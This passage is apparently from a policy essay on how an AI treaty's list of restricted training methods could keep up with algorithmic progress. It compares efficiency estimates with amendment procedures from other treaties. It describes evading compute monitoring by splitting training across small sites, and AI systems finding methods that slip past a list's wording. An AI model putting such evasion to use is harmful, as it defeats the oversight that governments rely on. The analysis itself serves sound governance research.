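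Reviewing training runs for novel methods would make it hard for the project to use its results in large monitored data centres. It could still use them on its own hardware, possibly at large scale. A study by Rahman, summarised by MIRI, simulated training spread across many sites that were each too small to trigger monitoring. In the simulation, less than $4 billion of hardware was enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the declared run.

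Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way of finding such projects. An agreement could pay informants, as the American financial regulator does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and could offer asylum to their families. An informant inside the project could also tell inspectors which training methods it used, which they could not learn from its electricity consumption.

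## How fast AI methods change and how fast lists can be amended

Inspectors can check a training run only against the list in force at the time. The optimizer Muon shows how quickly such a list could fall behind. Muon first drew attention in October 2024, in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By July 2025, Moonshot had used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. If somebody had proposed an entry on Muon in October 2024 and it had taken 600 days, as the chemical schedules' amendment did, the entry would have taken effect around June 2026, more than ten months after Kimi K2 came out.

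Nobody has measured how often this happens across the field. Researchers have estimated a related quantity, the amount of computation that better methods save each year.

### Estimating the rate of progress

The usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on standard collections of text. Newer models were mostly larger too, so the researchers had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. They began with a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

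$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The researchers then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. If a 2023 model predicts text better than a 2015 model of the same size, the formula treats it as if it were larger. Fitting the formula to the data gives the time in which effective parameters double, *T*ₙ, and the same for effective data, *T*_D. Computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up:

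$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

If each doubled every 16 months, for example, the computation needed for a given result would halve every 8.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date, which is untrue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates, reports a criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

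A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least training computation, and see how fast the amount needed fell. Few models have the necessary data, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this approach as a check and produced estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold.

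### What changes in 600 days

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress still differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates, the main one for running models and the others for training them, to get 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, which is based on the cheapest model to reach each capability level and depends on subjective weights.

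If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by a factor of *r* to the power *t*/365 in *t* days. The table applies this formula to the 600 days of the chemical amendment and to the 30 days that an emergency change lasts under MIRI's draft.

| Estimate | Fall in one year | Fall in 600 days | Saving in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 4% |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 7% |
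| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 6-fold | 9% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 44-fold | 17% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | about 840-fold | 29% |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run just below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would after 600 days match a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the original methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A developer could therefore legally train an equivalent of either model before an amendment lowering the limit took effect. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same limit would permit the equivalent of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after 600 days.

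These calculations assume that the rate is constant, that developers adopt new methods at once, and that research continues as it would without an agreement. They also apply rates measured while training runs were growing to runs that a treaty would hold below a limit, which probably overstates the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company used the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the new methods would be only 2.5 times as efficient. Some methods help more in larger runs, and developers under a compute limit would not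 get that extra benefit.

### The jump in 2026

OpenAI's latest data also fit poorly with a constant rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analysed the figures for 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second.

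Multiplying the threefold figure by seven would be a mistake, because the published trend combines the effects of better methods and more computation, both of which reduce loss. The test sample was also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, though he doubts that the jump is an artefact.

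The same data show almost no difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly between those releases, mostly through post-training and learning to reason, the kind of gain Kaplan warned perplexity would miss. A committee that used loss to decide when to revise its list would have seen little reason to act in that time.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a forum comment on METR's analysis, offers an ordinary explanation for the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the timing, although the comment's author doesn't claim to know that it is right. If it is, the steep part of the curve may not last. For an amendment procedure, however, a burst could be worse than steady progress. Inspectors might see nothing new for two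 years and then get a dozen unfamiliar methods in a single training run, all of them already in use inside the company.

### Which changes a list would catch

Efficiency figures can make a list look more fragile than it is, because a few changes may produce most of the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed common components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the tested changes introduced since the LSTM, an older kind of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

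Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a rebalancing of model size and training data after research in 2022 showed that developers had been using too little data. A committee could easily have listed the first change but would probably have missed the second, because developers only had to change two numbers. An approved list from 2021 that named the transformer and AdamW would have allowed the second change, a nearly fourfold improvement by their estimate, unless it also fixed the ratio of data to parameters.

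Better data is even harder to put on a list. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, better data had cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The figure for model designs excludes the gains from adopting the transformer, which was already the starting point in 2019.

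Those gains, spread evenly over six years, are about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold a year from models. An approved list that covered architectures and optimizers but not data, and stayed unchanged for 600 days, would hold back a gain of about 1.4-fold and let through one of about twofold. MIRI's definition of a method does include data curation, but inspectors would have to decide whether a slightly different filter or a fresh copy of the internet was a new method.

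Both experiments were small, using at most about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results by several powers of ten to estimate the effect at 2023 scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. A list of model techniques might therefore restrain frontier developers more than one would expect from the 3.7 figure.

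### How small the experiments can be

The original transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100 chips could now perform in a few hours. That is 1/250 of the level at which training would begin to be monitored under MIRI's draft. The FLOP figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the study behind MIRI's statement that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. For each of 36 pretraining innovations, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. Nine innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations.

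Barnett counts only published experiments, not failures or the later tests that showed a method worked in larger models. Those tests matter because many ideas that look good in a small model stop helping in a large one. Other methods can look unimpressive until somebody scales them up. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they trained both to a lower loss. A secret project with eight chips could still have noticed an eightfold advantage, so a small team can discover some important methods even when their benefits grow with scale.

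Scher concludes that no known mechanism could reliably find every cluster of eight chips, but that researchers who want to validate their ideas at scale become easier to detect. In Barnett's data, innovations that needed more than negligible computation used about 2.5 times as much each year, a trend that favours inspectors. If that continued, the median such innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's upper limit.

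AI systems that do research have the opposite effect. Scher warns that they are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. They might also waste less computation on poor experiments. If an AI system needed half as much computation as a good human researcher, eight chips would do the work of 16.

Such systems could also make substitutes easier to find. A developer could give an AI system the text of an entry and ask for a method that performs as well but isn't covered by the wording. By April 2026, AI agents had earned credit for four recent contributions to the contest where Muon appeared. Drafters could use the same systems to look for gaps in their own wording before adopting it. This would at least remove the easy substitutes, but a developer would need to find only one gap that the drafters had missed.

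AI progress could also speed up. In Tadepalli's simulations, AI research with a fixed stock of chips kept accelerating in 49 per cent of cases, though Tadepalli doesn't treat this figure as a probability. In those cases, any fixed time limit for amending a list would be too slow before long.

### Faster ways to amend

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already lists through a procedure called adjustment. The secretariat sends out a proposal at least six months before a meeting of the parties. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change binds every party six months after the official notice, with no new ratification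 and no right to opt out. In September 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years. The adjustment took effect the following May.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The quick procedure applies only to chemicals already listed, so it could not be used for HFCs, which manufacturers had adopted in place of many of the banned refrigerants. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Governments first proposed controls on them in 2009, agreed on them in Kigali in 2016, and brought them into force in 2019. China joined in 2021 and the United States in 2022. An AI agreement that copied the quick procedure could lower a FLOP limit within about a year, but it could not add a new technique that quickly unless the parties also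 let the procedure add entries.

Amendments to the technical rules of the ship safety convention normally take effect by tacit acceptance, which means that governments consent unless they object and don't have to ratify the change. An amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time is not bound by the amendment. The earlier 1960 convention required two-thirds of the parties to accept each change, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever came into force.

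| Procedure | Time from proposal to force | Fall in computation at 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year | Position of a state that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical schedules, 2020 amendment | 600 days | 6-fold | 44-fold | Can force a vote, then bound |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | At least 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold | Bound if the required majorities agree |
| Ship safety, tacit acceptance | At least 24 months | 9-fold | 100-fold | Can object and stay exempt |
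| MIRI's emergency change | Immediate, for 30 days | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | Can stop it from continuing |

Tacit acceptance is more reliable than ratification, but it is not quick, since the convention allows at least a year for objections and another six months before a change applies. The right to opt out would also not work for a prohibited technique, because if one government could exempt its own developers, its rivals would have little reason to accept the ban.

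Removing that right raises the problem of binding states without their consent. The Montreal Protocol's double majority protects developing countries as a group from being outvoted by rich ones. An AI agreement could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of those without. But if the first group consists only of the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each again has a veto.

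Developers need to know the rules before they commit months of computation to a training run. Shipbuilders also needed to know the rules in advance, and governments now try to bring most amendments to the ship safety convention into force only once every four years. For AI, a fixed annual date, as in anti-doping, would be a better compromise between stability and speed. Even annual updates could lag behind new methods, since the optimizer Muon went from a contest to a trillion-parameter model in nine months.

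For numerical limits, the parties could avoid most amendments by agreeing on a formula in advance. A training limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold each year would reach 10²² after a little over four years. Every state would have consented to the whole schedule when it signed, and developers could plan around it. However, the parties might choose the wrong rate. If methods became ten times more efficient each year, then after two years a run at the reduced limit would match a run at about 11 times the original limit using the methods available at signing.

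The parties can't write a formula that names techniques that don't exist yet, so for new entries they could let a technical body impose a temporary restriction. It would apply only to training runs that start after the notice, and would last long enough for a vote under the ordinary procedure. Thirty days is too short for that vote unless the members already agree. A year would match the Montreal timetable, but governments would then have to let a committee stop their own companies from using a technique for a year, based on evidence that other states had not yet accepted.
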